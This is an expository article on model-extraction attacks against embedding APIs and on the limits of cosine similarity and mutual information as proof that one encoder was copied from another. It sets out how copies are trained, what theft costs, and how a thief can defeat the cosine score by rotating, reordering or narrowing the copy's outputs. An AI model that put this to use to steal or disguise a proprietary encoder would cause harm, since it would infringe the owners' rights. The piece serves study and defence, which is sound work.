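# Mutual information and cosine similarity as tests of whether a stolen encoder copies its victim

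## Stolen encoders and what it means to copy one

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is called the input's representation or embedding. A good encoder puts similar inputs close together, so the positions of vectors relative to one another matter more than the individual numbers, which rarely mean much by themselves. A search engine can then answer a query by fetching the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's, and a small classifier can learn a new task from the vectors with few labelled examples.

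Companies sell the vectors but keep the network private. A customer sends an input through a programming interface, pays by volume and receives a vector. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) describes this business at OpenAI, Google and Cohere. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) lists low prices of $0.13 per million tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers, and $0.10 for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which returns 1,024. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* accepts images, video, audio and PDF files as well as text, and returns between 128 and 3,072 numbers.

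A rival can copy the encoder, called the victim, by training on these vectors, without seeing its weights. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores for how closely such a copy follows its victim. One is the cosine similarity of the two encoders' vectors. The other estimates their mutual information, which is how much knowing one encoder's vector reduces uncertainty about the other's. What either score can establish depends on how "copy" is defined and on whether anyone already knows that a theft took place.

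### How a copy is trained

*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can copy an encoder. The attacker needs a set of inputs, an account with the provider and an untrained network. The attacker sends a batch of inputs to the victim, collects the vectors it returns, and runs the same inputs through the new network. A loss function measures the difference between the two sets of vectors as a single number. The attacker adjusts the new network's weights to lower that number, then repeats the process with the next batch. The inputs need no labels and need not come from the victim's training data.

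Two losses are usual. Write $v_i$ for the victim's vector on the $i$-th input, $s_i$ for the copy's, and $n$ for the number of coordinates in each. Mean squared error takes the difference in every coordinate, squares it and averages:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(v_{ij}-s_{ij}\right)^2$$

It is zero only when the two vectors agree in every coordinate, and it treats each input separately. The contrastive loss InfoNCE compares inputs with one another. In a batch of $m$ inputs, the copy's vector $s_i$ has one correct partner, the victim's vector for the same input, and $2m-2$ wrong ones: the vectors that either encoder returns for the other inputs. The loss is low when $s_i$ lies much closer to the correct partner than to the rest:

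$$L_{\text{NCE}}(i) = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,v_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors from dissimilar ones. At $\tau=0.1$, a vector with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.5. Both losses push the copy's vectors towards pointing the same way as the victim's.

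The choice of loss greatly affects the copy's accuracy. Dziedzic and colleagues stole from a victim trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and tested the copies on CIFAR100, a task with 100 classes of small images. With 200,000 queries, the InfoNCE copy reached 53.4% accuracy and the mean-squared-error copy 22.6%, compared with 71.45% for the victim. The order can reverse with few queries. After 50,000 queries with images from CIFAR10, a similar collection with ten classes, the mean-squared-error copy classified CIFAR10 more accurately, at 75.7% against 61.8%.

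An encoder reveals more per query than a classifier does. It returns hundreds or thousands of numbers, whereas the attacker in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) receives only a classifier's top label. Dziedzic and colleagues measured the difference on a victim with 79.0% accuracy on CIFAR10. A copy trained on the victim's vectors reached 75.5%, and a copy trained on labels reached 66.9%.

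### What theft costs

The ImageNet victim in the 2022 experiments returned 2,048 numbers per image, and the attackers sent it at most 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the number of inputs in its training set. The copy scored 90.2% against the victim's 91.9% on Fashion-MNIST, where the task is to identify the type of garment in a small grey picture, but it trailed by more than fourteen percentage points on CIFAR100. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the cost of a smaller theft. Training an image encoder on CIFAR10 from scratch took 20 hours and $58.68 of computing, while stealing one that performed similarly took 0.62 hours and $11.83, including $10 in query fees.

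Those victims were research models, but Tamber and colleagues copied the live OpenAI and Cohere encoders. They bought vectors for 8.7 million queries and passages, at an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and trained copies on top of BERT, an open language model. The whole project cost under $300. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks scored from 0 to 100 by the quality of the top ten results, Cohere's encoder averaged 52.8 and its larger copy 47.1, while OpenAI's encoder averaged 52.5 and its larger copy 46.7.

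Lawful distillation uses the same technique to train a small "student" encoder on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and its results show how well the technique now works. Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025), in *LEAF*, trained a 23-million-parameter student to match the vectors of a 109-million-parameter teacher, using only the distance between the two vectors as the loss. Training took at most 100 hours on one graphics processor, and the student kept 96.1% of the teacher's BEIR score. The method needs only pairs of texts and vectors, so it works equally well on a teacher accessible only through an interface. *TALAS* (2026) likewise trains a text encoder from saved teacher vectors alone, so the teacher need not run during training. An attacker using this method would have to query the victim only once per text.

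Recent work on stealing image encoders deals with providers that defend themselves by rounding their vectors, zeroing the smaller coordinates or adding noise. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which such changes cut a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. Its own attack infers which defence the provider uses, then estimates the clean vectors, which raised the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) extends the basic method to another kind of data, using mean squared error to copy encoders for networks of linked items. By 2026, work on attacking other components treated encoder copying as background knowledge. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), for example, targets the image-slicing stage of closed vision-language models.

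### Three meanings of "copy"

In the narrowest sense, one encoder copies another if it returns the same vectors for the same inputs. Both losses aim at this, and a practical test is whether the two encoders are interchangeable. When Tamber and colleagues used their copy to encode the search queries and Cohere's encoder to encode the passages, the BEIR average rose from 47.1 to 51.9, close to the original's 52.8. If the two encoders' vectors had been in unrelated coordinates, the search results would have been useless.

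Yet two encoders can agree in this sense even if neither was copied from the other. Suppose two companies each distil the student encoder of Vujanic and Rückstieß, which anyone may use under a permissive licence. If each company's vectors lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that encoder's, the two companies' vectors for the same input lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. A comparison of the two products would show a near-perfect match, but if either company accused the other of theft, the accusation would be false.

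In a looser sense, an encoder is a copy if it returns the victim's vectors up to a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of coordinates. These are all orthogonal maps, which change the vectors but preserve their lengths and the angles between them. Suppose a victim returns (0.8, 0.6, 0) for one photograph and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for another. A thief copies it perfectly and then moves the first coordinate to the end, so the copy returns (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine between the two photographs is 0.96 in both encoders, and any search or classifier built on the copy works as well as before. But the cosine between victim and copy on the same photograph has dropped from 1 to 0.48. The drop is larger with hundreds of coordinates, and Dziedzic and colleagues found that shuffling a stolen encoder's output brought the cosine close to zero.

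In the remaining sense, provenance, one encoder copies another if its maker derived it from the other, whatever its outputs look like. This is the sense that would matter in court or under a licence. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a lawful example. Its smallest model learns partly from a teacher, but the loss compares only how the two encoders distribute similarity over a set of candidate documents for each query. The teacher's and student's vectors may therefore have different numbers of coordinates, which rules out a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison. Even the angles can differ, because adding the same constant to all of a query's similarity scores leaves the distribution unchanged. The student gets part of its skill from the teacher, but there may be no rotation that maps one encoder's vectors onto the other's.

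If two encoders produce matching vectors, their geometry also matches. But encoders can match in both ways without one being derived from the other, and a derived encoder may match its source in neither. A similarity score can measure the match directly, but it is only evidence of provenance, and that evidence is weaker the more often unrelated encoders also match.

### Measuring a known theft and proving an unknown one

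A researcher who steals an encoder in a laboratory experiment knows which encoder was copied from which, and needs a score that rises as the copy improves. An owner who finds a suspicious product on the market does not know whether its encoder was copied. A high score helps the owner only if encoders that were not copied from the owner's rarely reach it.

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed both scores for the laboratory case. They said they were concerned that a test of a defence can mislead if the stolen copies in it are poor ones that never captured the victim's behaviour, a failure that a measure of copy quality would reveal. To prove theft, they offered a separate statistical test that looks for traces of the victim's private training data. But they didn't keep the two purposes fully separate. They also checked whether the scores were higher for stolen encoders than for independent ones,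 and in an appendix they suggested that the scores could "further reinforce" the verdict of the ownership test. This makes it easy to treat a score as evidence of theft.

The owner's case is also harder in practice because both scores need the suspect's vectors for chosen inputs. A company that runs a stolen encoder inside a search product may reveal only search results. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows that an unordered set of retrieved documents can be enough to tell which of several known encoders a system uses. However, the method picks from a list of candidates and does not measure how closely an unlisted encoder resembles a victim.

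### Why task accuracy is a poor measure

Encoders can also be compared by performance instead of by their vectors. The usual procedure freezes the encoder, trains a single linear layer on its vectors to perform a labelled downstream task, and records the accuracy on new examples. This accuracy shows well enough whether a stolen encoder is commercially useful to the thief. It is not a valid measure of copying, because an encoder can be good at a task without being derived from the victim, and a real copy can be bad at it. Dziedzic and colleagues report accuracies for a victim trained on CIFAR10 that show both failures. The other datasets here are STL10, which also consists of everyday objects and animals, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers.

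| Encoder | CIFAR10 task (%) | STL10 task (%) | SVHN task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, trained on CIFAR10 | 87.4 | 73.4 | 49.5 |
| Copy, 50,000 STL10 queries | 86.8 | 73.0 | 49.8 |
| Copy, 50,000 SVHN queries | 61.2 | 51.7 | 54.8 |
| Copy, 500 SVHN queries | 22.3 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Independent, trained on STL10 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN | 57.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 |

On the STL10 task, the independent encoder trained on STL10 scores closer to the victim than the best copy does. The copy made with 50,000 house-number queries scores about the same on this task as an independent encoder trained on house numbers. Much of the variation in the table reflects how well the training images fit the task. The task also reduces 512 numbers per image to one of ten labels, which discards most of the evidence.

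Sha and colleagues found that agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy's classifier and the victim's give the same answer, rose almost in step with accuracy. But they compared only stolen encoders, and a better copy will naturally do better on both measures, so their result gives no reason to think that an accurate encoder of unknown origin is a copy. For graph data, accuracy may not even show whether an encoder has been trained. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) cites several studies in which an encoder with random weights often did about as well as a trained one.

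Any score for copying therefore needs a set of encoders to calibrate it. Dziedzic and colleagues used four kinds. The victim, compared with itself, gives the highest value the score can take. Stolen copies, made with between 500 and 250,000 queries, show whether the score rises with the quality of the copy. A randomly initialised encoder shows how much similarity arises just because both networks process the same inputs. Independent encoders, trained without the victim's outputs or its private training data, show how encoders that were not stolen score.

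Their independent encoders all learned from different datasets than the victim, and some also had a different architecture. This leaves out the innocent encoder most likely to resemble the victim, one that a competitor honestly trains with a similar architecture on the same public data. ImageNet is public, and many laboratories have trained encoders on it without querying anyone else's encoder.

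## The cosine similarity score

Dziedzic and colleagues compared the encoders' vectors directly instead of relying on task accuracy. Their cosine similarity score, C, is the cosine of the angle between the victim's and the suspect's vectors for the same input, averaged over inputs.

### How to compute it

Suppose both encoders return vectors with $d$ coordinates, where $d$ is the encoder's width, written $n$ in the loss functions above. The calculation has four steps.

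1. Pass the same $N$ inputs through both encoders to get the victim's vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and the suspect's vectors $s_1,\dots,s_N$. Dziedzic and colleagues used 20,000 images from the victim's private training data.
2. Average each encoder's vectors over the inputs, giving the mean vectors $\bar v$ and $\bar s$, and subtract the mean from every vector. This is called centring.
3. Divide each centred vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1.
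4. Take the dot product of the two vectors for each input, average over the inputs and drop the sign.

$$\hat v_i=\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert},\qquad \hat s_i=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\lVert s_i-\bar s\rVert},\qquad C=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\cdot\hat s_i\right|$$

The victim compared with itself scores 1. Multiplying all of one encoder's vectors by the same number, or adding the same vector to each, doesn't change the score. Reordering one encoder's coordinates generally changes it, as in the earlier example with two photographs.

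### Why the vectors need centring

An encoder's vectors often share a large offset, which can dominate the cosine if step 2 is skipped. Suppose a victim returns (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9) for four inputs, and a suspect returns (10, 11), (10, 9), (9, 10) and (11, 10). All eight vectors lie close to (10, 10), so the cosine is above 0.99 for every input. After centring, the victim's vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the suspect's are (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each pair is perpendicular and C is 0, so the high cosine came entirely from the offset.

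More generally, suppose the offset makes up a share $q$ of the average squared length in both encoders, and the two offsets point the same way. The uncentred cosine will then be about $q$ even if the encoders have nothing else in common. In practice, offsets often point roughly the same way. The ResNet image networks in the 2022 experiments end by averaging values after an earlier step has replaced the negative ones with zero. The coordinates of their output vectors are therefore all zero or positive, so the cosine between two such vectors cannot be negative. If each coordinate were the absolute value of a separate draw from a bell curve centred on zero, two unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64.

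*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes the same distinction when comparing models. A model's mean shifts all its vectors equally, so it cancels when one input's vector is subtracted from another's. It still affects the cosine between two models' vectors for the same input, and can also lower that cosine if the models' means differ. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) rotated the vectors of one image-and-text model to match those of another. Correcting for the difference in means then raised the cosines significantly, but retrieval results stayed largely the same.

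Dziedzic and colleagues describe their centring in two ways. The main text subtracts the mean of each coordinate over the inputs, as in step 2, which reliably removes an offset. An appendix instead subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, which removes an offset only if it is the same in every coordinate. This would remove an offset of (10, 10) but turn (10, 0) into (5, −5).

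### Why stealing raises the score

The cosine between two vectors of length 1 determines the distance between them. For unit vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=(a-b)\cdot(a-b)=a\cdot a-2\,a\cdot b+b\cdot b=2\,(1-a\cdot b),$$

because $a\cdot a$ and $b\cdot b$ are both 1. The distance is 0 when the vectors are identical, $\sqrt2$ when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Dziedzic and colleagues also measured half this distance directly. Its average for their independent encoders was 0.70 or 0.71, which agrees with $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$ for perpendicular vectors.

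Mean squared error, the first of the two usual stealing losses, is the squared distance between the raw vectors divided by the width. The raw vectors need not have length 1, so the identity does not apply directly. If $\theta$ is the angle between them,

$$\lVert v-s\rVert^2=\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2-2\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert\cos\theta .$$

When the vectors' lengths are fixed, the loss falls as the cosine rises. Dziedzic and colleagues treat lowering the loss and raising the cosine as equivalent, but the equivalence is exact only for unit vectors. A copy that returned each of the victim's vectors at half its length would have a cosine of 1 but still a substantial loss.

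A small loss does guarantee a high cosine, however. If the copy's error is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the length of the victim's vector, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the cosine is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. For example, an error of 30% means a cosine of at least 0.95. The guarantee holds for the raw vectors but not for C. If the victim's vectors have a large offset, a copy that has learned little except the offset can have a small relative error and a C near zero.

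The contrastive loss InfoNCE is computed from cosines. Let $p$ be the fraction inside its logarithm, which is the share of the total weight that falls on the correct partner. Raising the cosine with that partner by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the loss by about $(1-p)\,\delta/\tau$, so training always pushes the cosine up, but less strongly as $p$ approaches 1. For example, Dziedzic and colleagues used a batch of 256 and a temperature of 0.1. With these settings, suppose the 510 wrong partners are all perpendicular to the copy's vector. Then $p$ is 0.23 at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.94 at a cosine of 0.9, so the push is about 13 times weaker at 0.9. An InfoNCE copy can therefore reliably pick out the right partner while its cosine is still well below 1.

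An attacker can also train the copy to maximise the cosine. *SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) compared this with minimising mean squared error or mean absolute error, and the cosine produced more accurate copies in most settings. Apart from the centring, the attacker is then training the copy to score well on C.

### Why independent encoders score near zero

Dziedzic and colleagues expected independent encoders to have an average cosine near zero, and cited Cong and colleagues for this. But Cong and colleagues' argument is about a watermark. The owner picks a random secret vector, and an ordinary encoder's vectors should be almost perpendicular to it, because a random vector with hundreds of coordinates is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The vectors from two trained encoders are not random in this way, since both encoders process the same photograph and may have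 learned to pick out the same things in it.

The better explanation is that the training loss does not determine an encoder's orientation. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a contrastive loss depends only on dot products between vectors from the same model, which don't change when all the vectors rotate together. SimCLR, the method behind most of the 2022 encoders, applies its loss to the output of a small extra network that the trainer later discards, but the conclusion still holds because the first layer of that network can undo any rotation. An encoder's orientation therefore depends on its random starting weights and on randomness in training.

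*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes five separate trainings of one autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, on images of handwritten digits. The five learned the same structure but in incompatible coordinates. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) treats direct comparison of independently trained networks as ill-defined until they are in common coordinates. Gupta and colleagues found cosines near zero between image vectors from separately trained image-and-text models, but a single rotation made the vectors agree closely, so the low scores did not mean that the models had little in common.

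The same can happen with a perfect copy. In the example with four inputs, the suspect's centred vectors are the victim's turned by 90 degrees, so C is 0. With more coordinates, a rotation gives some inputs positive cosines and others negative ones, which largely cancel in the average.

It is possible to work out how close to zero the average should be. The following calculation is original and comes from none of these papers. Suppose a thief copies the victim perfectly and then applies an orthogonal map $Q$ chosen uniformly at random, so that $\hat s_i=Q\hat v_i$. The average cosine before dropping the sign is

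$$A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\cdot Q\hat v_i=\sum_{j,k}Q_{jk}K_{jk},\qquad K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\hat v_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix $K$ records how the victim's vectors spread over different directions. Each entry of a random orthogonal matrix has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and different entries are uncorrelated. So $A$ has mean 0 and variance $\frac1d\sum_{j,k}K_{jk}^2$.

That sum depends on how many directions the encoder really uses. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $K$, which are the shares of the spread along its main directions and add up to 1. The sum of the squared entries of $K$ equals $\sum_k\lambda_k^2$. If the spread falls equally on $r$ directions, each share is $1/r$ and the sum is $1/r$. For an uneven spread, $r=1/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ serves as the effective number of directions. The result is

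$$\text{mean of }A=0,\qquad \text{standard deviation of }A=\frac{1}{\sqrt{rd}} .$$

With $r=50$ and $d=512$, the standard deviation is about 0.006. With $d=2{,}048$, the width of the ImageNet victim, it is about 0.003. The value of $r$ is only illustrative, but these standard deviations are about the size of the scores that Dziedzic and colleagues report for independent encoders, which run from 0.0001 to 0.009 in the main comparison. An appendix adds an encoder trained on STL10 that scores 0.015 against the SVHN victim, which is 2.4 standard deviations from zero if $r$ is 50 but only about one if $r$ is 10.

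Testing more images does not bring the average cosine closer to zero, because all the inputs go through the same rotation and those that lie in similar directions get similar cosines. A single input's cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.044 at a width of 512. Averaging 20,000 unrelated cosines would divide that standard deviation by 141, but averaging these divides it by only $\sqrt r$, which is about 7 when $r$ is 50.

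A ResNet cannot produce every rotation, because its coordinates are never negative, but it can produce any reordering, since exchanging two units along with their connections does not change what the network computes. A random reordering gives almost the same result, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{r(d-1)}$, provided that each vector's coordinates add up to zero, which the appendix's method of centring ensures. Otherwise, the average is slightly positive and equals the share of the spread in which all coordinates rise and fall together.

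If two encoders use the same number of directions, one would expect a score of 0.001 whether they are unrelated and arrange the inputs differently, or one is a perfect copy of the other in different coordinates. Dziedzic and colleagues' own shuffled copies show that the second case occurs in practice.

### The absolute value and the level expected by chance

C takes the absolute value after averaging the cosines, whereas the formula in the 2022 paper takes the absolute value of each input's cosine, and the text describes averaging the results. The order hardly matters for a good copy, because most of the cosines are positive, but it makes a large difference for an independent encoder, because positive and negative cosines can cancel out only if they keep their signs.

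Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions. Its density is

$$h(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(\sin\theta)^{d-2},\qquad 0\le\theta\le\pi,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. As $d$ grows, $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$ becomes tiny except near a right angle. Cai and colleagues show that the angle's distance from 90 degrees, multiplied by $\sqrt{d-2}$, approaches a standard bell curve. At a width of 512, about 95% of random pairs are within five degrees of perpendicular.

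The cosine of such an angle is close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its average size without the sign is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} .$$

The average absolute cosine similarity between two random directions is 0.035 at a width of 512 and 0.018 at a width of 2,048. The same averages apply to any two encoders whose relative orientation is random, including a victim and its randomly rotated copy, because a random rotation sends each vector to a random direction. If Dziedzic and colleagues had averaged absolute values, their independent encoders should have scored around these levels. The published scores are much lower and match the signed averages in the paper's appendix.

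| Victim | Independent encoder | Signed average cosine | Published score | Expected mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Trained on SVHN | 0.00013 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR10 | Trained on CIFAR100 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| SVHN | Trained on CIFAR10 | −0.009 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SVHN | Trained on CIFAR100 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet | Trained on SVHN | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
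| ImageNet | Trained on CIFAR100 | −0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |

The published figures therefore appear to be the absolute value of an average, whereas the written formula averages absolute values. An investigator who followed the formula might get 0.035 for an innocent encoder, which is the level expected by chance. The investigator might then compare it with the published 0.0007 and wrongly conclude that the suspect was 50 times more similar to the victim than an independent encoder should be.

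### Lawful models that share a checkpoint

Independent encoders score near zero only if their orientations arose separately. But developers build many models by fine-tuning a checkpoint, which means taking the weights saved from earlier training and continuing to train them on new data. Two companies that lawfully fine-tune the same public encoder can therefore have a high C, much like the two that distilled one. Both products start with that encoder's coordinates and keep them if fine-tuning changes the vectors only moderately.

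In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's internal vectors. Chopra fine-tuned four separate versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model from Google, one each for logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and compared the vectors before and after fine-tuning at three layers. The cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in every case, and at least 0.996 at the shallowest of the three layers.

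Chopra compared each version with the original and not with the others, but the distance identity gives a lower limit on the average cosine between two versions. An average cosine of 0.96 means an average squared distance of 0.08. If two versions are each this far from the original on the same inputs, the average squared distance between them is at most four times as large, or 0.32, so their average cosine is at least 0.84. If the two fine-tunings moved the vectors in unrelated directions, their average cosine would be about 0.92.

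These results do not directly show how high C would be, because Gemma is a text generator, not an encoder. Chopra also did not centre the vectors, so a large shared offset may account for part of the similarity. When Chopra rewrote the vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, the cosine for the logic version at the deepest of the three layers was only 0.557.

Other fine-tuned models moved further from their originals. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, tracked an image encoder as they fine-tuned it on eight tasks and found that its cosine with the original typically stayed above 0.6 at most layers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning of a language model and about 0.95 with a gentler method. Even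 0.6 is far above chance, although these vectors too may share an offset.

However, a shared checkpoint does not guarantee a high score. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), standard fine-tuning of the image-and-text model CLIP reduced its CKA with the original to 0.40. CKA compares how two encoders arrange the same inputs and is 1 when the arrangements match, so this was a considerable change. A company may also add a new output layer with random starting weights, which can orient its final vectors differently from those of other encoders built from the same public checkpoint.

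The shared checkpoint does not have to be a finished model. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes 2020 experiments in which researchers trained two networks from one checkpoint with the training data in different orders. When the checkpoint came early in training, but not too early, every blend of the two final sets of weights also had low error. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this was true once the networks shared the first 20% of training. Blending would normally fail if the two networks had arranged their units differently, so the result suggests that a network settles on its coordinates fairly early.

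Dziedzic and colleagues report no independent encoder that started from the same checkpoint as the victim, so their near-zero scores don't show how high such an encoder would score. An owner who finds a high C needs to rule out a shared starting checkpoint before treating the score as evidence of theft.

### Copies that score low

A real copy can also have a low C, or no C at all. The dot product requires vectors of equal width, and a thief may prefer a smaller network with a narrower output. Cong and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which returns 512 numbers, to steal from a ResNet-50, which returns 2,048. They added a linear layer to the smaller network to make the widths match during training. The copy reached 72.8% accuracy on STL10, compared with 78.3% for the victim. A thief could remove the extra layer after training and sell the 512 numbers, and the owner could not then calculate the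 cosine directly. Padding the shorter vectors with zeros would allow the calculation, but it would pair coordinates that have no reason to correspond.

Even at equal widths, the thief can choose a loss that ignores orientation. For example, the copy could learn only to reproduce the distances between the victim's vectors for different inputs:

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert-\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert\bigr)^2$$

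This loss is zero if the copy returns $s_i=Qv_i+c$, for any orthogonal map $Q$ and any fixed vector $c$. The loss is the same for every orientation, so the copy's orientation depends on its starting weights, as an independent encoder's does. If those weights make every orientation equally likely, the average cosine again has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{rd}$, even though the copy has learned the victim's geometry perfectly.

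Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for models that encode both images and text. If two such models assign the same similarities between images and texts, and the examples are varied enough, an orthogonal map turns one model's image vectors into the other's. The similarities do not determine which orthogonal map it is.

Son and colleagues found this combination of matching geometry and low cosine in two image encoders, neither a copy of the other. The encoders had the same architecture and width but were trained on different images. Their CKA was high across corresponding layers, while the cosine between their raw vectors was "extremely low". This is indirect evidence about theft, but it shows that real networks can arrange inputs in much the same way and still have almost no cosine similarity.

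A thief loses little by training the copy on distances, since a product built entirely on the copy works equally well whatever the orientation of the copy's output. The copy would then have a low C from the start, without the thief having to reorder or disguise its output.

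## What mutual information between two encoders measures

The cosine score fails on a rotated copy because it compares the two encoders' vectors coordinate by coordinate. Mutual information depends only on how much knowing one encoder's vector reduces uncertainty about the other's, so a thief cannot lower it by shuffling coordinates. Its drawback is that its exact value is the same between a victim and almost any working encoder, whether or not that encoder was stolen.

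### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity $A$ measures how uncertain its value is. If $A$ takes the value $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its entropy in nats is

$$H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

When there are $k$ equally likely values, this is $\ln k$, so a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a fair die 1.792. The joint entropy $H(A,B)$ applies the same formula to the pair. If the two quantities overlap, the pair is less uncertain than the two separate entropies added together, and the difference is the mutual information:

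$$I(A;B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B).$$

It is zero when the quantities are independent. For quantities with finitely many values, it cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies.

Consider four equally likely photographs and four toy encoders that each return a single number.

| Photograph | Kind | Colour | Detailed | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| White dog | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
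| Black car | 1 | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| White van | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Kind and Colour each have an entropy of 0.693 nats, and their four pairs of values are equally likely, which gives a joint entropy of 1.386. Their mutual information is therefore zero, so knowing that a photograph shows an animal does not help to predict its colour. Kind and Detailed share 0.693 + 1.386 − 1.386 = 0.693 nats, because the value of Detailed determines the kind. Detailed and Scrambled share 1.386 nats, the most that four photographs allow, even though the numbers in the last column are arbitrary.

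### Why coordinates don't matter

A function is invertible if it never sends two different vectors to the same one. Applying such a function to $B$ relabels its values without changing how often each occurs or which values of $A$ accompany it. All three entropies and the mutual information therefore stay the same.

The same holds for continuous quantities. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, express the continuous case as the highest value obtainable by sorting each side into bins:

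$$I(A;B)=\sup_{\kappa,\kappa'} I\bigl(\kappa(A);\kappa'(B)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ range over all possible binnings. Every binning of $B$ corresponds to a binning of the transformed $B$, so the highest value is the same.

Mutual information therefore stays the same under far more transformations than the cosine score does. Rotating the vectors, stretching some coordinates more than others, cubing every coordinate or appending zeros doesn't change it. It is also defined for encoders of different widths, for which the cosine is undefined.

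But mutual information also stays the same under changes that would ruin an encoder. Suppose a thief makes a perfect copy and then randomly reassigns its vectors among the photographs, so that a cat gets the vector of a lorry. A search engine built on this encoder would return nonsense. Yet each photograph still has its own vector, so the mutual information with the victim is unchanged. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give a milder example of two networks whose outputs have the same mutual information with the correct class, even though a single threshold separates the classes in one output and the other needs a more complicated rule.

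### Why a stolen copy and an independent encoder get the same value

Dziedzic and colleagues write the mutual information between victim and stolen copy as $I(f_v,f_s\mid D_P)$, where $D_P$ is the victim's private training data. The bar usually means "given", but here it must mean that the inputs come from $D_P$, so the choice of input is the only source of randomness. If the bar meant that the particular input was known, there would be no uncertainty about either encoder's output vector, and the mutual information would be zero.

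Write $X$ for the input, $A$ for the victim's vector and $B$ for the suspect's. The argument has three premises.

1. Each encoder is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same vector.
2. The inputs are $N$ distinct items, each equally likely.
3. Each encoder gives different inputs different vectors.

It follows that $A$ takes $N$ equally likely values, so $H(A)=\ln N$, and likewise $H(B)=\ln N$. The pair $(A,B)$ also takes exactly $N$ equally likely values, one for each input, so $H(A,B)=\ln N$. Therefore

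$$I(A;B)=\ln N+\ln N-\ln N=\ln N.$$

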